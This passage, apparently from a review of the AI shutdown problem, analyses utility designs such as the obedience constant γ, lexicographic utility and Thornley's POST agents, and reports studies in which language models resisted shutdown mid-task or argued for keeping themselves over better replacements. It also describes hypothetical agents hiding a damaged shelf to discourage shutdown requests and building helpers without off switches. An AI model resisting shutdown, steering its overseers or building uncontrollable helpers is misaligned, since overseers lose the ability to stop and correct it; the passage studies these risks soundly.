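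They also disagree about what training can achieve in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favour staying on, by swapping rewards between states the agent has never visited. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, and one that has learned to honour requests may honour an unfamiliar one.

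Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about requests in this way. But the staff most need a shutdown button when training has gone wrong, and then they can't assume that it taught the robot to respect requests. His tree also covers only part of the problem, because on the branch where nobody has asked for anything, the robot faces Thornley's original choice, and blocking the button still scores 9 against 5. A robot that expects a request can prevent people from making it, and so never has to disobey it. This violates Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem, which requires an agent not to prevent requests. An agent that only dislikes disobeying requests has no reason to let people make them, unlike an agent that learns from them, such as the robot in the off-switch game.

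### A constant for doing as told

Benavoli and colleagues write the second reason as a utility function. An outcome has two parts: a, which is 1 if the robot is off and 0 if it is running, and x, the result of its task. The staff's instruction is a*, which is 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "keep running". They set three conditions:

- When the instruction is to shut down, the robot never blocks the shutdown.
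- When the instruction is to keep running, the robot never causes a shutdown.
- Its preferences between task results don't depend on whether it is running or off, and its preference between running and being off doesn't depend on the task.

The third condition expresses the idea that a shutdown command is an emergency stop, with the same importance whatever the robot is doing. For a fixed instruction, it allows them to write the robot's utility as a sum, with one term for being on or off and one for the task:

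ν(a, x) = ν₁(a) + ν₂(x)

According to their Proposition 6, the robot can meet the first two conditions in every case only if ν₁ depends on the instruction. Suppose it doesn't, and being off is always worth g more than running. If task results range from 0 to 10 parcels, g must be more than 10 to stop the robot from giving up a shutdown for more parcels. But the second condition requires running to be worth over 10 more than being off, so g must also be less than −10, and no number is both.

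Their solution is to add a constant γ whenever the robot's state matches the instruction. With γ = 20 and a ten-parcel shift, the values are:

| Instruction | Running, ten parcels sorted | Off, none sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 30 | 0 |
| Shut down | 10 | 20 |

The robot does as it is told in both rows. The constant γ has to be larger than the difference between the best and worst task results, which is 10 here, but it has no upper limit, so 1,000 would also work. This is an advantage over a fixed bonus, which had to lie between 7.5 and 12 for the same shift. A fixed bonus of 1,000 would make the robot press its own button, whereas a robot with a γ of 1,000 would lose 1,000 by shutting down when the staff wanted it to keep running.

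A robot may not learn such a utility function from examples. If the data include which outcomes people preferred but not what they had asked for, the robot will learn to favour whichever state was more common, running or off. If the data also include the instructions, there may be too few examples to learn the pattern. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building γ into the robot and having it learn only the value of the task.

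The designer then has to decide how large to make γ. A value of 20 is enough for one ten-parcel shift but not for three, because disobeying could then gain the robot 30 parcels. The required value grows with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. Making γ infinite doesn't help, because infinity plus ten parcels is no more than infinity plus none, so the robot would have no reason to sort anything.

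### Priority without a price

Benavoli and colleagues use a *lexicographic* utility instead of an infinite constant. It ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. Each outcome gets two numbers. The first is 1 if the robot's state matches the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of the task. The robot compares outcomes by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. According to Proposition 7, this gives the same ranking as a sufficiently large γ. The lexicographic utility still works however many tasks the robot has, because no number of parcels can make up for disobeying.

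The robot's ranking is still complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. The robot ranks obeying with no parcels sorted below obeying with ten and above disobeying with ten. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one, but any chance of disobeying makes the gamble worse than obeying with no parcels sorted.

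Putting one goal above all others becomes a problem when nothing is completely certain. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot whose first priority is not to kill anyone. If someone asks it to drive out for coffee, it may refuse, because driving always carries a small risk of killing a person. They think shutdown is an easier case because "shut down when told" is a clear instruction and people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

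A robot can't always be certain of carrying out a clear instruction. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the staff will ask the robot to shut down and a 0.01 chance that its switch will then fail. Each inspection of the switch takes as long as sorting one parcel and halves the chance of failure. A robot with γ = 20 wouldn't inspect the switch, and one with γ = 1,000 would inspect it a few times. The lexicographic robot would inspect it all day, because each inspection slightly improves the first number and the robot considers parcels only when options tie on that number.

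A designer could tell the robot to ignore very small differences in the first number. But the designer would then have to choose a threshold, and many differences below it can add up to one too large to ignore. The lexicographic version removes the need to choose γ only if the robot can be certain of obeying, or if its options all carry exactly the same risk of failing to obey.

### Would the robot try to change the instruction?

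In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the instruction is fixed before the robot acts. A real robot may be able to influence whether the staff ask it to stop. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how much being off would set back its task.

Suppose a parcel is worth the same to the robot whether the robot is running or shut down. If the human colleague could sort all ten parcels after a shutdown, the robot would score γ + 10 whatever the staff asked for, so it would have no reason to prefer either instruction. But the third condition concerns only preferences, so it can hold even if nobody sorts any parcels while the robot is off. The robot then scores γ + 10 if the staff want it to keep running and γ if they want it to stop. It will obey either instruction, but it would much rather be told to keep running.

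The robot's response depends on what counts as the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues describe a* both as a command and as the person's willingness to shut the robot down. The warehouse staff may want the robot off but be unable to reach the button, in which case they are willing to shut it down but give no command. The third act below is to hide a damaged shelf, which lowers the chance that the staff want a shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1.

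| Act | If the instruction is a button press | If the instruction is what the staff want |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | γ + 5 | γ + 5 |
| Block the way to the button | γ + 9 | 0.6γ + 9 |
| Hide the damaged shelf | γ + 9 | γ + 9 |

If only a button press counts, the robot blocks the button however large γ is, because γ appears in full in every row. If the staff's wishes count, a γ above 10 makes blocking worse than leaving the button alone, since the robot would often be running against their wishes. But it would still hide the shelf, whatever the value of γ. The lexicographic robot behaves the same way, because its options tie on the first number and it then chooses by parcels.

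*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a simulation. An artificial "child" earns one reward for serving requests from a "mother" and another for its own activity, which her requests interrupt. It can also switch her off. When the reward for serving her was less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own activity, the child switched her off rather than ignore her requests. The paper concludes that, to prevent this, the reward for serving her would have to grow with the reward for the child's own activity.

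The incentive also remains if the third condition is false. Suppose the colleague will sort all ten parcels after a shutdown, but each parcel is worth half as much to the robot when the robot is off. A γ above 10 still makes the robot obey, but it scores γ + 5 if the staff ask it to stop and γ + 10 if they don't, so it would still like to influence whether they ask.

A designer could try to remove the incentive by using two constants, with the one for obeying a request to stop larger by 10. The robot would then be indifferent between the two instructions on a ten-parcel shift, but it would discourage requests to stop on a twenty-parcel shift and encourage them on a five-parcel shift. The extra 10 is again a fixed bonus, and recalculating it for each shift would make it a compensation term.

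Making γ larger can even strengthen the incentive. If the switch fails one time in a hundred, the robot risks losing γ every time the staff ask it to stop. Hiding the shelf is worth about 4 more than leaving everything alone if γ is 20, and about 8 more if γ is 1,000. For the lexicographic robot, hiding the shelf raises the chance of matching the instruction from 0.995 to 0.999. Because this robot puts obedience first, it would discourage requests even if that meant giving up the whole shift's parcels.

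### Is γ a bonus or a preference?

γ behaves like a preference in several ways. The value of being off after a request doesn't depend on what else the robot could have done, whereas it does with Armstrong's correcting term. The robot has the same utility function before and after the request, so a plan to obey remains its best plan when the request arrives. Being off because the staff asked also differs from just being off in a way that could justify valuing it more, as Broome requires.

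The way designers choose the size of γ, the value the robot places on obeying the staff's request to shut down, is a reason to doubt that γ is a real preference. They work out how much the robot could gain by disobeying and pick a larger number, whether or not the request matters that much. A real preference can be limited, since someone who would keep a promise at a cost of £20 but not £100 does care about keeping promises. If γ stays at 20 when the robot moves from a ten-parcel shift to a hundred-parcel one, the robot may disobey, but it still values obedience as much as before. If the designers raise γ to 110 for the larger shift, γ becomes a bonus for obeying, because they have changed the value of obeying the same request only because the robot has more to gain by disobeying.

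A constant γ therefore gives the robot a preference for matching its state to an instruction, rather than for being off. The robot is indifferent to whether the instruction comes. This preference does not amount to caring about what the staff want, because a robot that cared would not hide a damaged shelf from them. To give the robot a reason to leave the shelf in view, a designer would have to add the uncertainty of the off-switch game, so that the robot expects to learn something from the staff's reaction. That reason would weaken as the robot became more confident that it already knew how they would react.

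## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

The fixed bonus, the compensation term and the constant γ all determine how being off compares with running, but a designer could leave that comparison out. The robot would then rank the ways a morning's work might go, and separately the ways a full day's work might go, but would never rank a morning's work against a full day's. Thornley reached this idea by proving three theorems about when an agent interferes with its shutdown button, then looking for an assumption that a designer could drop.

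### Three theorems

The first theorem is about an agent that can block the shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. Its choice affects only the chance that the button is pressed, not what happens if it is or isn't pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it looks at least one step ahead, and that it doesn't care for its own sake about what it did to the button. He also assumes that it doesn't mind probability moving between two equally good results, and that it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers gambles with a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

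The warehouse robot shows how the proof works. The robot has a 0.9 chance of running if it blocks the button, 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, and 0 if it presses it. Running is equally good after any of these acts, because the same work follows and the robot doesn't care what it did to the button. Being off is also equally good after any of them, so the acts differ only in how likely they make each result. A robot that prefers running therefore blocks the button, while one that prefers being off presses it.

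The proof does not depend on how strong the robot's preference is. A robot that would give up only a thousandth of a parcel to keep running will block the button as reliably as one that would give up a hundred parcels. But if the robot prefers neither result, the last assumption implies that it has no preference among the acts either.

The second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom be in that position. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the menu, any tie between a short and a long trajectory breaks with the slightest improvement to either one. This generalises the argument that the agent that discovers facts could have ties in at most 6 of its 36 pairs.

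The third theorem suggests that an agent's preference for running is likely to be strong enough to do harm, even though blocking a button usually takes time and energy. It keeps the assumptions of the second theorem and adds that the agent cares only about how well it does at each moment and about when someone presses the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which requires little patience, and is indifferent to an extra day in which it discovers nothing. Then discovering 50 facts today and shutting down tonight is as good to the agent as discovering 50 today, none tomorrow, and shutting down after that. It prefers discovering none today and 101 tomorrow to either of these, so it will give up 50 facts' worth of work today to avoid being shut down tonight. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent with no patience would be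 of little use.

Thornley doubts that designers could train the robot to dislike every kind of interference with its shutdown button. If they penalise it for standing in front of the button, it may learn to dislike only that, and later build a decoy button or talk the staff out of pressing the real one. Even a general dislike of interference might be too weak when the robot has unusually much to gain from it. He therefore turns to the assumption that the robot's preferences are complete.

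### Ranking only trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between trajectories in which it shuts down at different times.

Suppose the staff may shut the warehouse robot down at noon or in the evening. The robot prefers sorting four parcels by noon to sorting three by noon, and ten by evening to nine by evening. But it has no preference between sorting three by noon and ten, or even a thousand, by evening. It has a separate utility function for each shutdown time, and no constant determines how values in one compare with values in the other.

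Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. A lack of preference can be either indifference or a *preferential gap*. If the robot picks at random between a noon shift with three parcels and an evening shift with ten, adding a fourth parcel to the noon shift shows which it has. An indifferent robot would now reliably pick the noon shift, because that shift was exactly as good as the evening shift and is now slightly better. A POST robot would still pick at random, so it has a preferential gap. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete. No single utility function can represent them, because the evening shift would need the same utility as both noon shifts, which have different utilities.

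People have such gaps too. Thornley might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although he would always take mint with chips over plain mint. Adding raisins to the mint would make him choose pistachio, so his gap has a limit, but the robot's does not. Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size, and logic doesn't seem to require one. But an unlimited gap makes the robot quite unlike a person who finds two flavours hard to compare. Few people who wanted parcels sorted would choose at random between having one sorted by noon and a thousand by evening.

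### From no preference to leaving the button alone

Thornley argues that a robot that chooses at random between shutdown times need not block its shutdown button half the time, because a capable agent at work won't face a plain choice between shutdown times. Each of its options will be a lottery that leaves some chance of every shutdown time. If the agent gave one of those times a probability of zero, no evidence could ever raise that probability, and the agent would bet everything it had against that time for no gain. Thornley counts two lotteries as having the same length if they give some chance to all the same shutdown times, even if the chances differ. The robot can have preferences between lotteries of the same length.

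Those preferences depend on a further principle, that an agent with no preference among several results won't pay to make some of them more likely. Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to decide which free flavour a customer gets. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. If she let the wheel decide on Monday, when she could have picked a flavour herself, it would be odd for her to pay to bias it on Tuesday, when she couldn't pick.

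For the robot, shutdown times correspond to the flavours. Suppose it sorts three parcels by noon and ten by evening, that blocking or pressing the shutdown button takes as long as sorting one parcel, and that the button fails one time in a hundred.

| Act | Parcels if shut down at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening | Chance of running until evening | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
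| Block the button | 2 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Press the button | 2 | 9 | 0.01 | 2.07 |

A robot that maximises expected parcels blocks the button. The POST robot doesn't, because blocking it would mean delivering one parcel fewer, whether the robot shuts down at noon or in the evening. In return, the robot would only change the chances of two results between which it has no preference. It doesn't press the button either, for the same reason. Thornley calls this Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times. The robot would do the same if it could deliver a thousand parcels in a full day, whereas a fixed bonus would have to change with the size of the job.

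The proof has to extend the gaps from single trajectories to lotteries. For lotteries with no shutdown time in common, Thornley assumes that an agent never prefers one to another unless it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Lotteries that share only some shutdown times are harder, because an agent might reasonably prefer a gamble that is very likely to turn out better and can't turn out worse. Thornley constructs six gambles over three equally likely states. Each gamble is better than the next in two states and has a gap with it in the third, and the sixth is better than the first in the same way. An agent that based its preferences on these advantages would have circular preferences. He concludes that a POST agent will have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries, assuming it wouldn't follow some advantages of this kind and ignore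 others that were just as good.

The principle that an agent won't give anything up to get one option over another when it has no preference between them is more doubtful than the ice-cream shop example makes it seem. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this principle. For example, if an agent sent to fetch coffee bribes the barista to hand over one of two identical cups, it wastes its user's money, and its trainers will correct it. But that user doesn't care which cup arrives, whereas the warehouse staff would usually much rather have a thousand parcels than one. If the robot could legitimately arrange a longer shift by giving up a parcel, ordinary training would reward it for doing so. Training for usefulness could therefore work against the principle in exactly the cases where Neutrality depends on it.

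### A common scale without a common level

Neutrality settles a choice only if one option is at least as good as the other for every shutdown time, and in many choices neither option is. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can either earn its user $1 now or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the agent is shut down early, and investing is better if it is shut down late.

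For such cases Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. He assumes that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms within each shutdown time, that its preferences are transitive, and that it obeys a weak form of independence. It then ranks acts by a sum:

V(f) = Σ w_t · u_t(f)

Here u_t(f) is the utility the agent expects from act f, given that it shuts down at time t. The weight w_t is the same for every act. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would instead use p_f(t), the probability of shutting down at time t if it does f. If the weights are also equal across times, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

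Designers can set the weights by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. For instance, if the agent is indifferent between an extra dollar in a short trajectory and an extra 50 cents in a long one, it acts as if the short trajectory were half as likely as the long one.

This gives the shutdown times a common scale but no common level. Adding 1,000 to every value in the noon function would add the same amount to every act's total, so it would not change how the acts rank. Such a flat bonus also had no effect on the earlier robot when it couldn't reach its button, but this robot can reach its button. As Thornley puts it, the agent behaves as if it were certain it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown, while its actual beliefs remain accurate.

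This robot plans for every shutdown time, unlike the compensated robot, which planned as if nobody would press the button. If it counts the parcels that its human colleague sorts after a shutdown, labelling scores 8 + 3 = 11 and sorting without labelling scores 10 + 0 = 10, so it labels.

But the weights stay the same when the agent gets new evidence. Suppose the agent with $3 to gain learns that it has a 0.99 chance of an early shutdown. Investing would then earn its user 3 cents on average, and taking the dollar would earn $1, but investing still scores 3 and taking the dollar scores 2. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making long-term investments when they are almost certain to be shut down first. His own agent can make the same mistake, unless its designers chose weights close to the real chances.

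Neutrality also gives the robot no reason to keep its shutdown button working. If a wire is loose, fixing it would mean one fewer parcel and would only make an early shutdown more likely, so the robot doesn't fix it. Thornley aims only for agents that don't resist shutdown, which is less than Soares and colleagues asked for.

### When interfering costs nothing

The robot will leave its shutdown button alone only if interfering has some downside for it. Thornley thinks it almost always will, because working on a barrier takes time away from the robot's job. He discusses several exceptions.

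An agent with no preference about when it is shut down could still block its own shutdown by accident. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. It would have left the button alone if it had been somewhere else, so several buttons in different places should be enough of a safeguard.

Another exception arises if an agent that resists shutdown and is still running would conclude that it is powerful and can make more paperclips than it thought. Resisting then looks better than not resisting if the agent runs for a long time, and worse if it runs for a short time, so Neutrality doesn't determine whether it resists. Thornley expects such an agent to resist as feebly as it can, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the feeble attempt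 raises the agent's chance of continuing to run from 0.1 to 0.1001.

The last exception is more serious, and it resembles the effect that made the compensated robot rush its work. Suppose an agent earns $1 in each of two periods, and a coin toss decides what a third period would be worth. After a bad toss, it is certain to run through the third period and earn nothing. After a good toss, it would earn $3 in the third period, but it has only a one-in-five chance of still running. Its expected total if it runs to the end is $2.50. Now suppose that before the toss it can build a machine that will resist its shutdown if the toss is good, raising its chance of still running after a good toss to four in five. Good tosses then make up more of the cases in which it runs to the end, so the expected total in those cases rises to $3.33. The agent therefore builds the machine, since if it shuts down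 earlier it earns $2 with or without the machine.

After the toss, the same agent wouldn't pay anything to resist, so it has to commit itself in advance, which will usually cost something too. With equal weights, the agent in this example doesn't build the machine if it costs more than about 42 cents. People could discourage such commitments by making them expensive, but they would first have to anticipate them.

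### Money pumps

Decision theorists' standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose an agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent is willing to make but that leaves it worse off than when it started. Suppose the robot is due to work a noon shift with four parcels, and someone offers to swap that shift for an evening shift with ten. The robot has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Someone then offers to swap the evening shift for a noon shift with three parcels, and again it may accept. It now has one parcel fewer than if it had refused both swaps. If it decides each swap at random, this happens one time in four.

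The robot might notice that people could trick it out of its parcels, and protect itself by filling the gaps in its preferences. It might then start to care about when it shuts down, which is a greater danger for a designer than people actually tricking it.

Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by resolute choice. The robot could plan never to end up with the three-parcel noon shift after giving up the four-parcel one. It would then refuse the last swap, even though it has no preference between the two shifts on offer. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on past events. Thornley thinks this hardly matters, because a designer only needs the agent to be able to behave this way, and it clearly can.

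Resolute choice caused trouble earlier for the robot with two goals, which stuck to its plan to sort parcels even after the button gave it a new goal. A POST robot's preferences stay the same throughout, so its plans don't commit it to ignoring a press. The money pump would also have few chances to work, because an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks all lotteries that give some chance to the same shutdown times, and Thornley expects the agent to face only those once it is at work.

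However, there are also money pumps for agents that violate independence, and Thornley accepts that his agents do. In his example, an agent prefers X to Y but reverses its preference when a coin toss might replace either one with Z, much as the compensated robot did when choosing between bays. An agent that changed its preferences to avoid this could begin to resist shutdown. He thinks such changes would be difficult and take significant resources, and that a neutral agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. This is less reassuring than his reply about incompleteness, because it depends on people monitoring the agent.

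### Training an agent to vary its lifespan

An agent in training can usually tell exactly what state its environment is in. In that case, at least one of the best ways to behave involves no randomness, so training may well produce an agent that always picks the same shutdown time. Thornley describes a way to make choosing randomly earn more reward. The agent repeatedly chooses between a short and a long trajectory. It earns less reward for picking a length that it has picked before, and it can't see or remember its earlier picks.

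In a simple version with two rounds, doing the job as well as possible earns 1 per round, and repeating a trajectory length halves the second reward. An agent that always picks the long trajectory earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An agent with memory could alternate lengths and earn 2. An agent without memory does best by picking each length with probability 0.5, which earns 1.75 on average. Wasted effort still reduces the reward, so the agent also has a reason to do the job well at whichever length it picks. The researchers call this reward DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories).

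They evaluate the trained agents in two ways. The first measure, also called Neutrality, is the entropy of the lengths that the agent picks:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that picks the longer trajectory 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always picks the longer trajectory scores 0.

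The other measure, Usefulness, compares the agent with the best possible performance at each length:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) · (coins expected at length l) / (most coins anyone could expect at length l)

The coins come from the test environments, which are small grids. An agent moves up, down, left or right, collects coins by stepping on them, and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. Thornley and four colleagues first tried the method on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and Thornley reports that it worked well. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) used it to train deep reinforcement-learning agents, which learn with large neural networks, and that these agents came close to the highest possible scores on both measures.

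High scores show that an agent can vary its shutdown time without losing its skill at the task. A designer wants an agent that would refuse to make sacrifices for a better chance of staying on, but high scores alone don't show this. The agent must also follow the principle about such sacrifices when its shutdown time is uncertain.

Thornley thinks POST should be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because POST is simpler. Whether an act counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Whether two trajectories have the same length doesn't depend on what people want.

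### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents much less useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. The agent can collect one coin in two steps or two coins in five. A standard agent steps on the button and collects two coins. An agent with the highest possible Neutrality plays the short game half the time, so it averages 1.5. Both agents score 1 for Usefulness, because each does as well as possible for the length of game it plays. If the long game offered 100 coins, the standard agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5, but both would still score 1.

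He compares the neutral agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that, whether or not he is jailed, he will be better off not having paid. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent does the best it can for each length of time it might run before being shut down, and ignores how its actions affect when it is shut down.

Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, based on a case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The owner will wish she had kept the $10 whether or not she comes back to a smashed windscreen. She should still pay, because she would rather lose $10 and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long trajectory over a short one, so its reasoning contains no mistake.

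This shows that the agent is consistent, but Thorstad objects that its users do care when it is shut down. Thornley concedes this with his own example. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly and have a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2 and have a 1% chance of earning the same $100. On average, honest work brings in $100 and stealing brings in $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

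He replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about the law, for example by lowering the value of stealing from 2 to 0, after which it works honestly. Training would have to get POST right the first time, but people could then correct the agent's other preferences as often as needed. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, though a smaller one if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

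Cullen and colleagues also accept that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness, which they think the expected number of coins captures better. The loss may be even larger at work than in Thorstad's game. If a neutral robot could get a longer shift by filling in a form that took as long as sorting one parcel, it would never fill in the form, rather than doing so half the time.

An agent with no preference about when it is shut down can still prefer to avoid other ways of being put out of action. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a robot hit by a car hasn't been shut down. He imagines a litter-collecting robot that will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. Crossing a busy road gives it an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, and waiting for a gap gives it 3. The robot waits, because the signal comes at the same step either way and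 waiting has the higher average score, 3 rather than 2. A warehouse robot could likewise charge its battery and avoid forklifts.

### Helpers that nobody can switch off

An agent that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown button might still build other agents that interfere with shutdown. Soares and colleagues raised this problem, and people have since discussed it on the AI Alignment Forum. For example, a robot with no preference about when it is shut down could build helpers simply because more helpers can sort more parcels.

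Thornley thinks that if an agent with no preference about when it is shut down were to create a helper, the easiest way would be to copy itself, and the copies would have no such preference either. To get a capable helper that did have one, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face the problem of making the helper do what the agent wanted. Thornley also thinks people could watch for an agent creating such a helper more easily than for every possible form of resistance to shutdown.

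An agent usually has to give something up to act secretly, too. In one example, an agent can secretly or openly build a machine that will resist shutdown on its behalf. Building it secretly costs $1 and carries a 0.01 chance of immediate shutdown, while building it openly costs 50 cents and carries a 0.99 chance. The neutral agent builds it openly, because it is 50 cents better off at every later shutdown time and no worse off if it is shut down immediately.

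But a dangerous helper might be quicker to build than a safe one, even without any secrecy. Suppose fitting a working off switch takes as long as sorting one parcel, and a helper without a switch would sort six more parcels after the staff had shut the robot down at noon. If the robot counts those parcels, leaving out the switch is better for every shutdown time, so Neutrality requires the robot to leave it out. The designers could tell the robot to count only parcels sorted before its own shutdown, but then it would have no reason to label anything for its human colleague. If they let it count later parcels too, the staff could still switch the robot off at noon, but the helper would carry on sorting.

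## How language models respond to their own shutdown

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The developers of today's models did not choose a value for being off. If a model places any value on being off, it acquired that value in training, so researchers have to infer it from what the model does, as the inspector did with the second-hand robot.

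A model that keeps working after someone tells it to stop may be trying to finish its task, or its instructions may have confused it. It may also be imitating the many stories in which a machine resists being switched off, or it may value continuing to run. Its behavior would reflect a state-dependent preference only if it values running for its own sake.

### One replacement, two roles

A role swap is the closest test of whether a model's choice depends on its own position. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a newer one. Each scenario gave both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the newer system's average was up to 5 percentage points higher. Each model made the decision twice with the same scores, once as the system in use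 and once as the proposed replacement.

The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios with varied wording. They measured what they call the self-preservation rate, which is how often a model recommended keeping the old system when the model was the old system, but replacing the old system when the model was the new one. The rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It was highest for a fast version of Grok 4 (77.7 per cent) and lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.5 per cent). GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3 per cent.

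A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would reverse its advice in the opposite direction just as often. Migliarini and colleagues give the full breakdown for six models. Five of them made the opposite reversal in about 1 per cent of scenarios or fewer, so random answers don't explain their results.

A model would produce this pattern if it valued being the system in use. Suppose it counts switching systems as a loss of 1 point of performance and being the system in use as a gain of 1 point. As the old system, it recommends a replacement only if the new one is more than 2 points better. As the new system, it recommends itself for any improvement. It therefore reverses its advice only when the difference is below 2 points. In the experiment, reversals did become rarer as the difference grew.

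In one example, a model noted that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to "mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention". None of these were in the prompt. A lawyer would do the same for any client she was given, so the model may have treated its role as a side to argue for rather than expressing a preference of its own.

Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the two systems as outsiders. The advice models gave as outsiders agreed fairly well with the advice they gave as the new system, and much less well with the advice the most biased models gave as the old one. This shows that a model's role affects its advice, but not that facing shutdown does, because the outsider also has no side to argue for. A better control would be a model that speaks for the old system's supplier and will keep running whatever the company decides.

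Adding a sentence to the prompt changed the results considerably. The table gives self-preservation rates for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
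| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs, so its smaller changes mean little. Telling the standard version to put the company first removed more than a third of its reversals, which suggests that it had partly misunderstood whose interests it was supposed to serve. Migliarini and colleagues think the 32.1 per cent that remained after an instruction to accept replacement shows a robust objective that competes with instructions. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, since random answers would give 25 per cent.

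In another test, models played themselves and compared real products. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be shut down either way, so valuing its own operation can't explain the difference unless it counts its successor as itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its low self-preservation rate may reflect deference more than good judgement.

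### A shutdown announced in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of Palisade Research, tested whether thirteen models would resist being shut down partway through a task. According to Thorstad, the models had to solve a list of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

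Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown served any purpose. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if the shutdown interfered with the task, and to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

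*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90 per cent under a strengthened instruction. The two figures may come from different placements of the instructions, since the researchers tried both the user's message and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue that the conflict between the two instructions explains most of the effect. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to run the shutdown command, so even trying to hand in its answers early counted as non-compliance.

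| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep using the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last two sets of instructions, in 500 runs each. When Gemini received a warning but didn't comply, its written reasoning always referred to finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

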